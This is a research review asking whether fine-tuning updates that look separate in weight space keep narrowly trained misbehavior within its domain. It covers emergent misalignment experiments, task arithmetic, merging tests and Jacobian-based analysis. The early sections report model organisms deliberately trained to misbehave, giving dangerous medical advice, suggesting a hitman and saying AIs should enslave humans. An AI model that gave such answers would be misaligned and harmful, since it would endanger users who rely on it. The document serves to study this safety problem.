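# Weight-space separability and behavioral containment of narrowly fine-tuned misbehavior

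## Narrow fine-tuning, broad misbehavior and two meanings of "separate"

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to give it a skill or style its developers want. Researchers also fine-tune models on deliberately bad data to study how misbehavior arises and what effects it has. One such dataset pairs ordinary medical questions with bad medical advice. A model fine-tuned on it gives bad medical advice, as expected. When asked general questions unrelated to medicine, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world, it also sometimes gives harmful answers.

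Training on the medical data changed the same model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. Engineers can store that change as its own file and combine it with other files of the same kind. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, mixed the medical change with one learned from risky financial advice, and separately with changes learned from harmless tasks. Simple arithmetic on the weights produced working models that they could question and score. When a harmless change made up a tenth of the mix, most of the bad medical behavior remained.

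If the medical change is a distinct object that people can add, dilute or take away, does it follow that its effects stay within medicine? To answer this safety question, we first need to define some terms.

### Weights, updates and activations

A language model has billions of weights, and fine-tuning nudges many of them. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the total nudge a name. Write the starting weights as one long list of numbers θ_pre and the weights after fine-tuning as θ_ft. The task vector is the difference:

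τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Adding τ to the starting model at a chosen strength λ gives the weights θ_pre + λτ. Setting λ = 1 recovers the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ pushes the model away from the task. Merging by addition adds several vectors in the same way, as in θ_pre + λ(τ₁ + τ₂). For pairs of image-classification tasks, Ilharco and colleagues found that one merged model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models. This result did much to make fine-tunes look like modular parts.

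Most of the models discussed here store their change in a more compact form, a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter. The original weight matrices stay frozen. For a d × k weight matrix, training fits two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and the update is their product, ΔW = BA. Its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can act, is at most r. For a square matrix of width 5,120 and r = 32, the two thin matrices hold about 330,000 numbers, while a full update would hold 26 million. To merge two adapters, Zhou and Rodolà take a weighted sum of the updates, (1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂. One alternative is to average the thin matrices before multiplying them. This gives a different result because, as *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) points out, the product then also includes terms that combine factors from different adapters.

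A model's weights are the same for every prompt, whereas its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular prompt. The activations that matter most in this literature are in the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The model predicts the next token from this vector after the last layer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers and a residual stream vector of 5,120 numbers.

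Subtraction also works on activations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, ran the same prompts through a model before and after narrow fine-tuning and took the difference in residual-stream activations. Much of the difficulty in inferring behavior from the weights arises because a fine-tune has a single task vector but one activation shift per prompt.

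### The insecure-code experiment

The spread of misbehavior surprised even specialists. Jan Betley and colleagues released a preprint on it in February 2025, and the journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which a user asks for ordinary help with code and the answer contains a security hole, with no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out coding tasks, as it had been trained to do.

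Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model about unrelated topics. It suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate rose to about 50% with the later GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no misalignment. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for harmful behavior on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task.

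Two comparison models did not show the same broad misbehavior. One was trained on secure code, and the other was fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, which is the usual way to "jailbreak" a model by training. The jailbroken model complied with harmful requests but did not misbehave toward users who had asked for nothing harmful. The insecure-code model could misbehave toward such users, but it typically still refused openly harmful requests.

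In the most telling comparison, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code and changed only the user's messages, which now explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example for a security course. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned in the same way, although it learned to produce the same answers. The researchers take this as a sign that the intent behind the answers matters as well as their content, because insecure code looks malicious when given to an unsuspecting user but not when given in a lesson. A referee for *Nature* was unconvinced, and suggests in the peer review file, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, that the educational prompts may simply act as strong benign context, with no need for the model to perceive deception. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, but on either one, the outputs a model has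 learned to produce are a poor guide to how broadly the training will affect its behavior.

The control has also proved hard to repeat on a smaller model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both versions of the code data and drew 400 answers per model to the same eight questions. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%, which is, if anything, the reverse of the expected result. A finer measure, based on how the first training step shifts the probabilities of fixed answers, did separate the two datasets in the expected direction. Rates this low make a difference hard to detect in sampled answers, so the GPT-4o result still holds for that model but may not hold for every model.

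### Three public model organisms

Models fine-tuned on insecure code are awkward to study, partly because they often answer general questions incoherently. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues built three text datasets that avoid this problem and released models trained on them. Models that researchers deliberately fine-tune to misbehave, so that they can study the misbehavior, are now called "model organisms", a term biologists use for species such as fruit flies.

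The three datasets contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. In one medical example that Betley and colleagues reproduce, a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product is advised to use a home remedy for neutralizing bleach. In a sports example, a whitewater kayaker is advised that a helmet and life jacket are not strictly necessary. Each dataset covers one subject, yet the models trained on them gave misaligned answers to general questions up to 40% of the time, with coherence above 95%, according to the authors' replies in the peer review file. The released model organisms that later studies merge, subtract and probe are LoRA adapters on open models, and a single rank-1 adapter is enough to produce the effect.

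Each organism has two behaviors to measure. The trained behavior is the narrow misbehavior shown in the training data, such as bad medical advice. The broad behavior is how the model responds to questions outside that domain. To make the two measurements alike, Turner and colleagues' released materials include versions of the eight general questions set in a hospital or a doctor's office. For example, a question about boredom becomes one about boredom in a hospital. No such set existed for finance, so Zhou and Rodolà wrote one on the same pattern, which includes a financial advisor asking how to make a quick buck.

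### How a judge model scores an answer

A second language model, the judge, reads each question and answer and gives the answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. Under the rule in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, answers with coherence below 50 are excluded, and a remaining answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. The coherence threshold keeps garbled text from being counted as misaligned. The judge scores coherence separately from truth, so a fluent but completely wrong answer can still get a coherence score of 100.

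The broad misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers to out-of-domain questions that the judge rates as misaligned. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. If 10 are incoherent and 18 of the other 90 score below 30 for alignment, the rate is 18 out of 90, or 20%.

To check the judge, Zhou and Rodolà had a second judge model from another developer score 621 of the same answers, and one person score 62. On the yes-or-no verdict, both agreed with the first judge at a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent, but 62 answers scored by one person is a limited check on a judge that so many results depend on.

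### Why rates from different question sets do not compare

How often the insecure-code GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. As Nadaf notes, it did so in 20% of samples on the eight selected questions and 6% on a second set of 48, which Betley and colleagues had preregistered to check that the effect was not an artifact of the first eight.

This happens because a rate is an average over questions, and some questions draw misaligned answers far more often than others. Nadaf tested one organism on 83 groups of prompts and found misaligned answers on 58 of them, with rates from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. Zhang and colleagues found average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 depending on the question. The rate therefore depends heavily on which questions are chosen, and also on how they are worded. When Betley and colleagues asked the same eight questions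 but required the answer as a Python string, their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers, including some that had appeared aligned before.

Studies also differ in the judge. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a further study of how narrow misalignment spreads, uses a broad set of its own and a judge from a different company. The spread of practice is wide:

| Study | Question sets | Judge |
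|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | 8 selected, 48 pre-registered | GPT-4o |
| Nadaf | The same 8, plus wider sets | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24, 320 and 1,414 | GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano |
| *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* | 240 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |

So a 20% from one row and a 6% from another do not show that the first model is worse. A fair comparison puts a model and its control through the same questions, under the same judge. When a referee pressed Betley and colleagues on the drop from eight questions to 48, they replied in the peer review file that the exact size of the effect matters little, since it varies with the model and the prompt, and that the questions were meant to show that the effect exists. That is a reasonable answer for showing that the effect exists. But the choice of questions matters a great deal for a claim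 that a model's misbehavior does not reach beyond its domain, because a low rate may only mean that nobody asked the questions that would reveal it.

### Two claims that share a word

People can mean two things when they call a fine-tune "separate".

Weight-space separation is a property of the parameter updates from two fine-tunes. It holds when the updates can be told apart, when they have low cosine similarity (they point in nearly unrelated directions), or when engineers can add and remove them with little loss on their own tasks. Two updates can pass one of these tests and fail another.

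Containment is a claim about outputs. A fine-tune is contained if it changes behavior only on prompts from its training domain. Write f(x; θ) for the model's distribution of answers to a prompt x under weights θ, and D for the domain. Containment then requires

f(x; θ_pre + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) for every prompt x outside D.

Containment requires the fine-tuned model's answers to stay the same on every outside question. One such question that it reliably answers differently is enough to refute containment, while a thousand unchanged answers only make it more plausible. A broad misalignment rate of zero does not prove containment for a second reason, which is that an answer can change a good deal without scoring below 30.

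Separation places no condition on how a model answers prompts outside its fine-tuning domain. Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers and involves no prompts. A merging test does examine outputs, but typically on the tasks that went into the merge, such as medical questions for the medical adapter and financial questions for the financial one. A merged model can pass on both subjects without ever being asked an unrelated question, such as one about ruling the world.

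The inference under test is that if an update is distinct in the weights, its misbehavior stays in its domain. This follows only if an update that is distinct from other updates affects only its own kind of prompt. The definition of a task vector doesn't imply this, and an adapter modifies matrices that the model uses for every prompt. The medical organism already counts against the inference as a strict rule, since its adapter can be stored and mixed like any other, yet its answers go wrong well outside medicine. Separation could still make containment more likely without guaranteeing it. Whether it does depends on what the separation tests detect, and on whether fine-tunes that look unrelated in the weights still push the model's activations in a shared direction.

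## What merging and orthogonality tests measure

Separation in the weights can reasonably be read as a sign of compartments inside the model. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, concludes that distinct directions in the weights of large pretrained models correspond to localized, task-specific areas of function space, which describes a model by its outputs over all inputs, whatever weights produce them. The reasoning is that training on very varied data gives a model different internal features for different kinds of input, and fine-tuning on one kind mostly adjusts the features that kind uses. Updates from unrelated tasks should then point in unrelated directions, and adding one should not disturb the other. If so, a medical update would change the model's answers to medical questions and leave its other answers unchanged.

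Most of the evidence for weight-space separability comes from image classifiers, and much of it is solid. But a fine-tune can pass each of the usual tests and still change behavior far outside its domain.

### A low cosine is cheap

The cosine similarity of two task vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle (orthogonal). Ilharco and colleagues computed it for fine-tunes of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found most pairs close to orthogonal. The largest exceptions were among three tasks that involve digits (handwritten numbers, house numbers and traffic signs), so the measure does reflect some similarity between tasks. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025), which proposes a way to choose fine-tuning data, goes further and treats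 near-orthogonality as a sign of "disentangled task pathways".

Two unrelated updates are likely to have a cosine near zero in a high-dimensional space. Suppose they point in random directions in a space of d dimensions. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the first update lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore about 1/√d. For a network with 100 million parameters, which is small by current standards, that is 0.0001.

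Two unrelated directions in so large a space are nearly orthogonal even without specialization. A cosine of 0.02 looks like zero on a heat map, but it is 200 times the chance value and may reflect something the two fine-tunes share. "Close to orthogonal" can therefore describe either chance-level similarity or similarity well above chance.

Real updates are not random draws, because they start from the same weights and come from similar training procedures. Trained vectors can differ greatly from random ones. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports that the cosines between input embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to its tokens, are mostly above zero in almost all models. Embeddings are not task vectors, but this result suggests that comparing a cosine with 1/√d is not a full statistical test. A better comparison would use other fine-tunes of the same model, some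 on the same task with a different random seed and some on unrelated harmless tasks. If two harmless fine-tunes are as close to orthogonal as a harmful and a harmless one, the near-orthogonality is not specific to harmful training.

The angle between two updates reveals little about their effects, as a control in Ilharco and colleagues' experiments shows. Subtracting each task vector from CLIP cut the smallest model's average accuracy on the eight target tasks from 48.3% to 24.0%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length in each layer only cut it to 45.7%. By the calculation above, the random vector is almost orthogonal to every task vector. Most task vectors are also almost orthogonal to each other, so cosine similarity with them would not distinguish the random vector from a real fine-tune.

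Cosine similarity also ignores vector length. In *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), a heat map of cosines between tasks was almost uniform, while an information-theoretic measure showed clear groups among the same tasks.

### Retention depends on more than the angle

Merging tests usually report normalized accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on that task alone, averaged over tasks. By this measure, Ilharco and colleagues' paired merges scored 98.9%, and their best merge of all eight image tasks scored 91.2%.

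Orthogonal updates can merge badly, so orthogonality alone may not explain these figures. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, fine-tuned a model on one of eight image tasks with a learning rate ten times higher than for the others. The higher rate produced task vectors five to seven times as long, and including a single one in the merge lowered normalized accuracy by up to 14%, depending on the merging method. If one of two orthogonal vectors is six times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine of 0.99 with the long vector and only 0.16 with the short one, so the merged model mostly follows the longer update. Yoshida and colleagues also found that training the source models with label smoothing, a common technique that makes a classifier less confident, lowered normalized accuracy by up to 24%.

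The standard CLIP benchmark avoids the first problem because its updates are short. According to *Task Alignment* (2026), the longest of its 20 task vectors has length 2.79, while the shortest of four in a harder benchmark has length 12. Retention on the CLIP tasks is high partly because fine-tuning moved the weights so little.

Updates can also merge well without being orthogonal. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026), adding task vectors for text tasks worked well even when the vectors were correlated.

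Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested whether making adapters orthogonal helps them combine. They trained 30 adapters for an image generator, one per concept, and merged them in pairs. At each adapted layer, at most one of the two adapters could contribute to each output coordinate, so their contributions had a dot product of exactly zero. This did not make the concepts combine any more cleanly. As a control, the researchers dropped coordinates at random without enforcing orthogonality, and asked five people which images represented both concepts better. They preferred the orthogonal version to the control in 52.7% of comparisons, which is close to chance. They preferred plain addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of cases, probably because dropping coordinates lowers image quality. Five raters provide modest evidence,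 but the control is well chosen because it separates the effect of orthogonality from the damage caused by dropping coordinates.

High retention shows that after update B is added, the model still correctly answers most of the task A inputs it got right before. A theory of compartments must also cover inputs from outside the merged tasks.

### The containment clause in weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, wrote that theory down exactly. Take several tasks whose input domains D₁, D₂, … do not overlap, and add all their task vectors to the starting model, each at its own strength αₜ. The model is weight disentangled if

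f(x; θ_pre + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ_pre + αᵢτᵢ) for every x in Dᵢ

f(x; θ_pre + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ_pre) for every x outside all the domains

The first line rules out interference by requiring the merged model to behave on medical questions as if the medical update were the only one present. The second line requires containment, meaning that on questions that belong to none of the tasks, the merged model must behave like the model before any fine-tuning. For a single task at full strength, the second line is the definition of containment.

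A fully disentangled model would therefore settle the matter. A good score on a merging benchmark is weaker evidence, because a model can achieve it by satisfying only the first line. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call disentanglement the only necessary condition for task arithmetic, but their formal definition of task arithmetic already includes the second line, so their claim does not make every successful merge evidence for both lines.

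To measure how far a real model falls short, they introduced the disentanglement error for a pair of tasks:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ E_{x∼μₜ} [ dist( f(x; θ_pre + αₜτₜ), f(x; θ_pre + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ) ], with t = 1, 2

Here μₜ is the distribution of task t's own inputs, and dist is 1 if the two models predict different labels and 0 if they agree. The researchers drew 2,048 test images from each task. They labeled the first task's images with the first update alone and again with both updates, and measured the share of labels that changed. They did the same for the second task and added the two shares. If adding the second update changes the label on 5% of car photos, and adding the first changes it on 3% of satellite images, the error is 0.08.

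Every x in this formula comes from μ₁ or μ₂, so the error can be zero even if the second line of the definition fails completely. The measurement comes closest to testing containment when α₁ is 0. The first term then compares the starting model's outputs on the first task's images with those of a model that has only the second update. This tests whether the second update affects behavior outside its own domain, but only in the first task's domain, which is included because that task is part of the merge.

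Within these limits, the findings support the idea of compartments. For several pairs of image tasks, the error was low in a region around the starting weights and grew when the strengths exceeded 1. A text model showed the same pattern on movie-review sentiment and question answering. Pretraining seems to create this property. Small CLIP-style networks fine-tuned from random weights reached 48.5% on their own tasks, but merging them gave 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

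Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also looked for compartments more directly. They used a linearized CLIP, an approximation whose outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights. They broke down what this model uses to learn a satellite-image task into component functions, and found that these were significantly stronger on satellite images than on photos of cars. This is probably the best evidence for localization, but it compares the training domain with only one other dataset at a time, and the same paper shows that ordinary CLIP fine-tuning does not stay within the linear approximation.

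Ilharco and colleagues had already collected data relevant to the second line when they tested their eight fine-tuned models on ImageNet, a broad photo-classification benchmark outside the eight tasks. The accuracies below are averages over those models.

| CLIP model, smallest to largest | Own tasks, before and after fine-tuning | ImageNet, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.3% → 90.2% | 63.4% → 48.2% |
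| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% → 92.5% | 68.3% → 58.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.8% → 94.0% | 75.5% → 72.6% |

The standard examples of nearly orthogonal, easily merged updates passed the separation tests but still changed outputs outside their domains, so they were not contained. Training the smallest model to recognize one kind of image lowered its accuracy on images in general by an average of 15 percentage points. The drop was much smaller in the largest model. This loss is forgetting, which is a different failure from giving harmful advice.

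Later work also uses ImageNet, as the control in forgetting tests, where researchers subtract a task vector and check that the model otherwise stays intact. Those results are less reassuring than they look. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues chose the subtraction strength so that the model would keep at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy. The smallest model's score of 60.7%, down from 63.4%, is therefore largely a product of the selection rule. Average accuracy can also hold steady while many individual answers change, since new mistakes and new correct answers cancel out.

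### Larger models merge more easily

Compartments might still become more distinct as models grow. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the region of low disentanglement error widened with model size. They suggest that a larger network spreads the change over more parameters, so each one changes less and the model stays closer to its linear approximation.

The first large study of merging in language models supports the same conclusion. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM-2 at 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters on eight categories of task, such as summarization and sentiment analysis. They merged two to eight of the resulting expert models at a time, in 384 experiments. Larger models were consistently easier to merge. Merges also worked better when the starting model was instruction-tuned. With eight experts at 8 billion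 parameters, these merges kept 86% of the experts' performance, compared with 39% for merges built on plain PaLM-2. At 64 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned merges did nearly as well as the separate experts, and simply averaging the weights worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, turned the trend into a formula. They trained experts in nine domains (five branches of mathematics, three sciences and code) from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and evaluated 10,866 merged models. Their measure was cross-entropy, the model's average prediction error on held-out text, where lower is better. For a model of size N and k merged experts, the expected loss follows

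L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

L∞(N) is the floor that the loss approaches as experts are added, A(N) sets how much adding experts can lower the loss, and b is a small constant. With all nine experts, the average loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.430 at 32 billion, a drop of about 42%.

Some of the fall from 0.739 to 0.430 would occur even if interference between experts stayed the same, because a larger model predicts text better before any merging. Wang and colleagues still count lower loss for a fixed number of experts as one sign that a model is easier to merge. Their other criterion, that fewer experts bring the loss close to its floor, bears more directly on merging. Model size has a weaker effect on this criterion, because A(N) is small throughout and stays flat or falls gently as models grow. The main tests also use text from the experts' own nine domains, so they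 provide little evidence about containment.

Yadav and colleagues did test merged models outside the training tasks, and the results count against compartments. The tests covered four held-out categories, including natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and working out what a pronoun refers to. A score of 1 meant the same performance as the starting model, which is what every merged model should have scored under the second line of the definition. Most scored higher. Merging improved plain PaLM-2 at 64 billion parameters by about 30%. For the larger instruction-tuned models, the improvement grew as more experts were merged, and with more than six experts the merged model beat one trained on all eight categories together.

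This gain is useful to someone building a model, but it is a counterexample to containment, because a gain outside the training domain is a change in behavior, just as a loss is. The scores are for merged models, so we cannot tell from them which expert caused the gain. But if the experts had been fully disentangled, no combination of them could have changed the held-out scores.

The held-out tasks were probably not outside the domain the experts had learned. An expert trained on multiple-choice questions learns to read a passage closely and pick from a list of options, and both skills help with language inference. This makes containment hard to infer from the training data, because an update can affect a wider domain than its dataset covers, and the dataset's label does not show how much wider. For example, people would label the bad medical advice "medicine", but the model could have learned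 something closer to "advice", or a way of treating whoever is asking.

The effect of scale on merging also does not clearly extend to misbehavior. In the insecure-code experiments, broad misalignment was more frequent in GPT-4o than in weaker models, and more frequent still in GPT-4.1. The merging studies used different models, and the weights of these models are not public, so outsiders cannot check how well their fine-tunes would merge. Still, if more capable models were better at confining misbehavior to the context it was trained in, we would expect the rate to fall.

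### Training for separation

Instead of hoping for disentanglement, some researchers train for it. An early example is *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024), in which updating only the attention layers produced task vectors closer to orthogonal than updating the whole model. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, add a penalty to the training loss for each layer's update ΔW:

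‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are at right angles to each other and have length 1. It acts on each fine-tune separately, without comparing tasks, but the resulting task vectors were visibly closer to orthogonal to each other and merged better. On the largest CLIP model, normalized accuracy for eight merged tasks rose from 89.2% to 100.1%, so the merged model did as well as eight models each fine-tuned on one task. Liu and colleagues read this as a near-total absence of interference between tasks, which is fair for those eight tasks. Subtraction also became more effective. With attention-only fine-tuning on the same model, and under the same 95% rule, accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell to 14.7%, compared with 24.9% without the penalty, while ImageNet accuracy was about one point lower.

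*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) uses a different penalty, based on an approximation of the model's curvature. It brings the disentanglement error close to zero when both updates have equal strength, as they usually do in practice. This error is the same metric as before, averaged over the same kind of data, so it has the same limitation.

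Liu and colleagues quote the full definition but analyze only its first line in the main text, leaving the second, the containment clause, to an appendix. There they argue that an input from outside every domain "should ideally not rely" on any task's specialized features, so the updates should not affect it. They assume containment rather than prove it. Their ideal case requires different tasks to use entirely different features, which they acknowledge is rare in practice.

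Their proof also shows why orthogonality helps on the merged tasks but gives no guarantee on other inputs. In the linear approximation, an update's effect on a given input depends on its alignment with the model's sensitivity to its weights at that input. To show that task B's update has little effect on task A's inputs, Liu and colleagues use task A's own update as a stand-in for that sensitivity, reasoning that fine-tuning on those inputs moved the weights in roughly that direction. If the two updates are orthogonal, the effect is then small. A question about ruling the world has no such stand-in, because none of the merged models was fine-tuned on questions like it. The angle between the medical and financial updates therefore puts no limit on how much either one changes the answer.

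## How a distinct weight update can change behavior on every prompt

The medical update's effect on an answer about ruling the world depends on how sensitive that answer is to the weights it changed. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) warned that the change in a network's parameters might be a poor proxy for the change in its function, and proposed measuring the distance between two networks by their outputs instead. For small updates, calculus shows how much the two measures can differ.

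### From a change in weights to a change in answers

Let f(x; θ) be the model's output on a prompt x, written as a list of numbers, such as the scores it gives to each possible next token. If one weight moves slightly, each score moves at some rate. The Jacobian J(x) is the table of those rates at the starting weights, with one row per output and one column per weight. For a small update τ, the effects of all the weights simply add up:

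f(x; θ_pre + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + J(x)τ

Each entry of J(x)τ is the dot product of τ with one row of J(x), which is the gradient of one output. To first order, containment therefore requires

J(x)τ ≈ 0 for every x outside D.

The update must be almost orthogonal to the gradients of the model's outputs on every outside prompt. No second update appears in this condition.

A similar formula gives the overlap between the effects of two updates. Take the output change that each one causes on a prompt, multiply the two together and average over prompts:

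E[(J(x)τ₁) · (J(x)τ₂)] = τ₁ᵀKτ₂, with K = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)]

K has a row and a column for every weight, and its entries measure how much two weights affect the same outputs in the same way. If K were the identity matrix, this overlap would equal the dot product τ₁ᵀτ₂. That would require every weight to matter equally and no two weights to have correlated effects, which is implausible when billions of weights feed one shared computation. For any other K, two updates can have a dot product of zero and still overlap heavily in their effects.

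Using the same update twice gives τᵀKτ, the mean squared change in the output. If the average covers only outside prompts, this number measures how much the update leaks.

The same Jacobians show why training on one kind of prompt changes answers to another. A single training step on a prompt x′ moves the weights by −ηJ(x′)ᵀg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. The output on some other prompt x then changes by

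−η J(x)J(x′)ᵀg

The product J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much the model's sensitivities on two prompts have in common. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a version of this formula, with an extra factor for turning scores into probabilities, to study how training on one prompt shifts the first token of the answer to another. The first step of medical training would be contained only if the kernel between each medical prompt and each outside prompt were close to zero, at least in the directions that g selects.

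In current language models, the kernel can be large even where it should be negative. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) paired 410 factual prompts, such as "The capital of France is", with their negations, such as "The capital of France is not". For both prompts in each pair, they computed the gradient of the log-probability of the same answer, here "Paris". An update that makes "Paris" more likely after the plain prompt should make it less likely after the negated one, so the two gradients should point in opposite directions. Instead, their average cosine was 0.85 in Qwen3-4B, 0.86 in a 30-billion-parameter model of the same family and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B. A typical small update that makes "Paris" more likely after "is" will therefore also make it more likely after "is not".

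These pairs differ by one word and share an answer, and Chang and colleagues used only the gradients of the last block and the output layer. The gradients for a question about swallowed bleach and one about boredom could overlap much less. But the result shows that an update can carry over to another prompt in an unintended direction.

### Two models small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = (a + b)x. One fine-tune adds 1 to a and another adds 1 to b, giving the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1). These updates change different weights and have a cosine similarity of zero, so anyone with the weight files could tell them apart, add them or subtract them. Yet each update adds x to the output on every input, so the two fine-tuned models behave identically.

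The general formula gives the same answer. Here J(x) = (x, x), so the overlap τ₁ᵀKτ₂ is the average of x², which is also the mean squared effect of each update alone. The cosine between their effects is therefore 1. Adding the update to a and subtracting the update to b restores the original output on every input, although both weights have changed.

Something similar happens in language models. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers wrote a steering direction into a model's weights to change its behavior, then fine-tuned the model. In some cases the behavior largely reverted, but this came from other weight changes that left the edit almost intact. Fine-tuning undid 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%. Along the edited direction, the fine-tuning update had a mean cosine of only 0.071 with the change that would have reversed the edit.

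A second small model separates medical prompts from others. It represents each prompt by two features, φ, and computes f = w · φ, where w holds the two weights. Medical prompts have features (1, 1) and all other prompts have features (1, −1). The effect of any update is its dot product with the features:

| Update to w | Change on medical prompts | Change on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
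| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The update (1, 1) is contained and (1, 0) is not, yet their cosine similarity is 0.71, which would be very high for task vectors from different tasks. Two updates can therefore point in similar directions in weight space even when only one of them is contained.

The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but both change the answer to every prompt. The first has an effect of 1 on every prompt, and the second has an effect of 1 on medical prompts and −1 on the others. If half the prompts are medical, the overlap between their effects is also zero, because 1 × 1 on medical prompts cancels 1 × (−1) on the others. Comparing updates by their effects instead of their weights can therefore still miss a failure of containment.

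This toy model also shows that the theory of compartments is partly right. Training can produce a contained update, but that depends on how the trained model represents prompts outside the training set and on which weights training can change. Gradient descent on medical prompts moves w along the medical features, which produces the update (1, 1). This update is contained because the other prompts' features are orthogonal to the medical ones. If the other prompts had features (1, 0), the same training would change their output by 1, half as much as the medical output. If the developer froze the second weight, training would produce (1, 0), which would change the output on the other prompts even with orthogonal features.

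### Where the linear approximation fails

The approximation omits terms that grow at least with the square of the update's length, so it works best for short updates. Chang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B by moving one layer's weights different distances along the gradient of a target score. Up to a distance of 0.001, the score changed almost exactly as predicted. The actual change was about 89% of the prediction at 0.01 and about 21% at 0.1, where the prediction explained only 19% of the variation between prompts.

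Results for whole fine-tunes are mixed. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) found that fine-tuning often follows the linear theory when a prompt presents the task as filling in a missing word. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports approximation errors of 0.0065 to 0.018 for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on two simple tasks. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction.

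CLIP is a clear exception. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added all eight task vectors to the smallest CLIP model, it reached 71.4% accuracy on the eight tasks. A linear approximation of the model, with the same vectors added, reached 57.1%.

Developers can keep a fine-tune closer to the linear regime by penalizing its distance from the starting weights. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) proved a bound on the gap between a model fine-tuned this way and its linear approximation. They then trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa, a small language model. On a sentiment task, the strongest penalty cut the length of the update from 2.52 to 0.29 and the gap in outputs from 2.79 to 1.71, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. Weaker penalties didn't reduce accuracy, but several of them left a larger gap than no penalty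 at all. The proof assumes squared loss, which developers rarely use to train language models.

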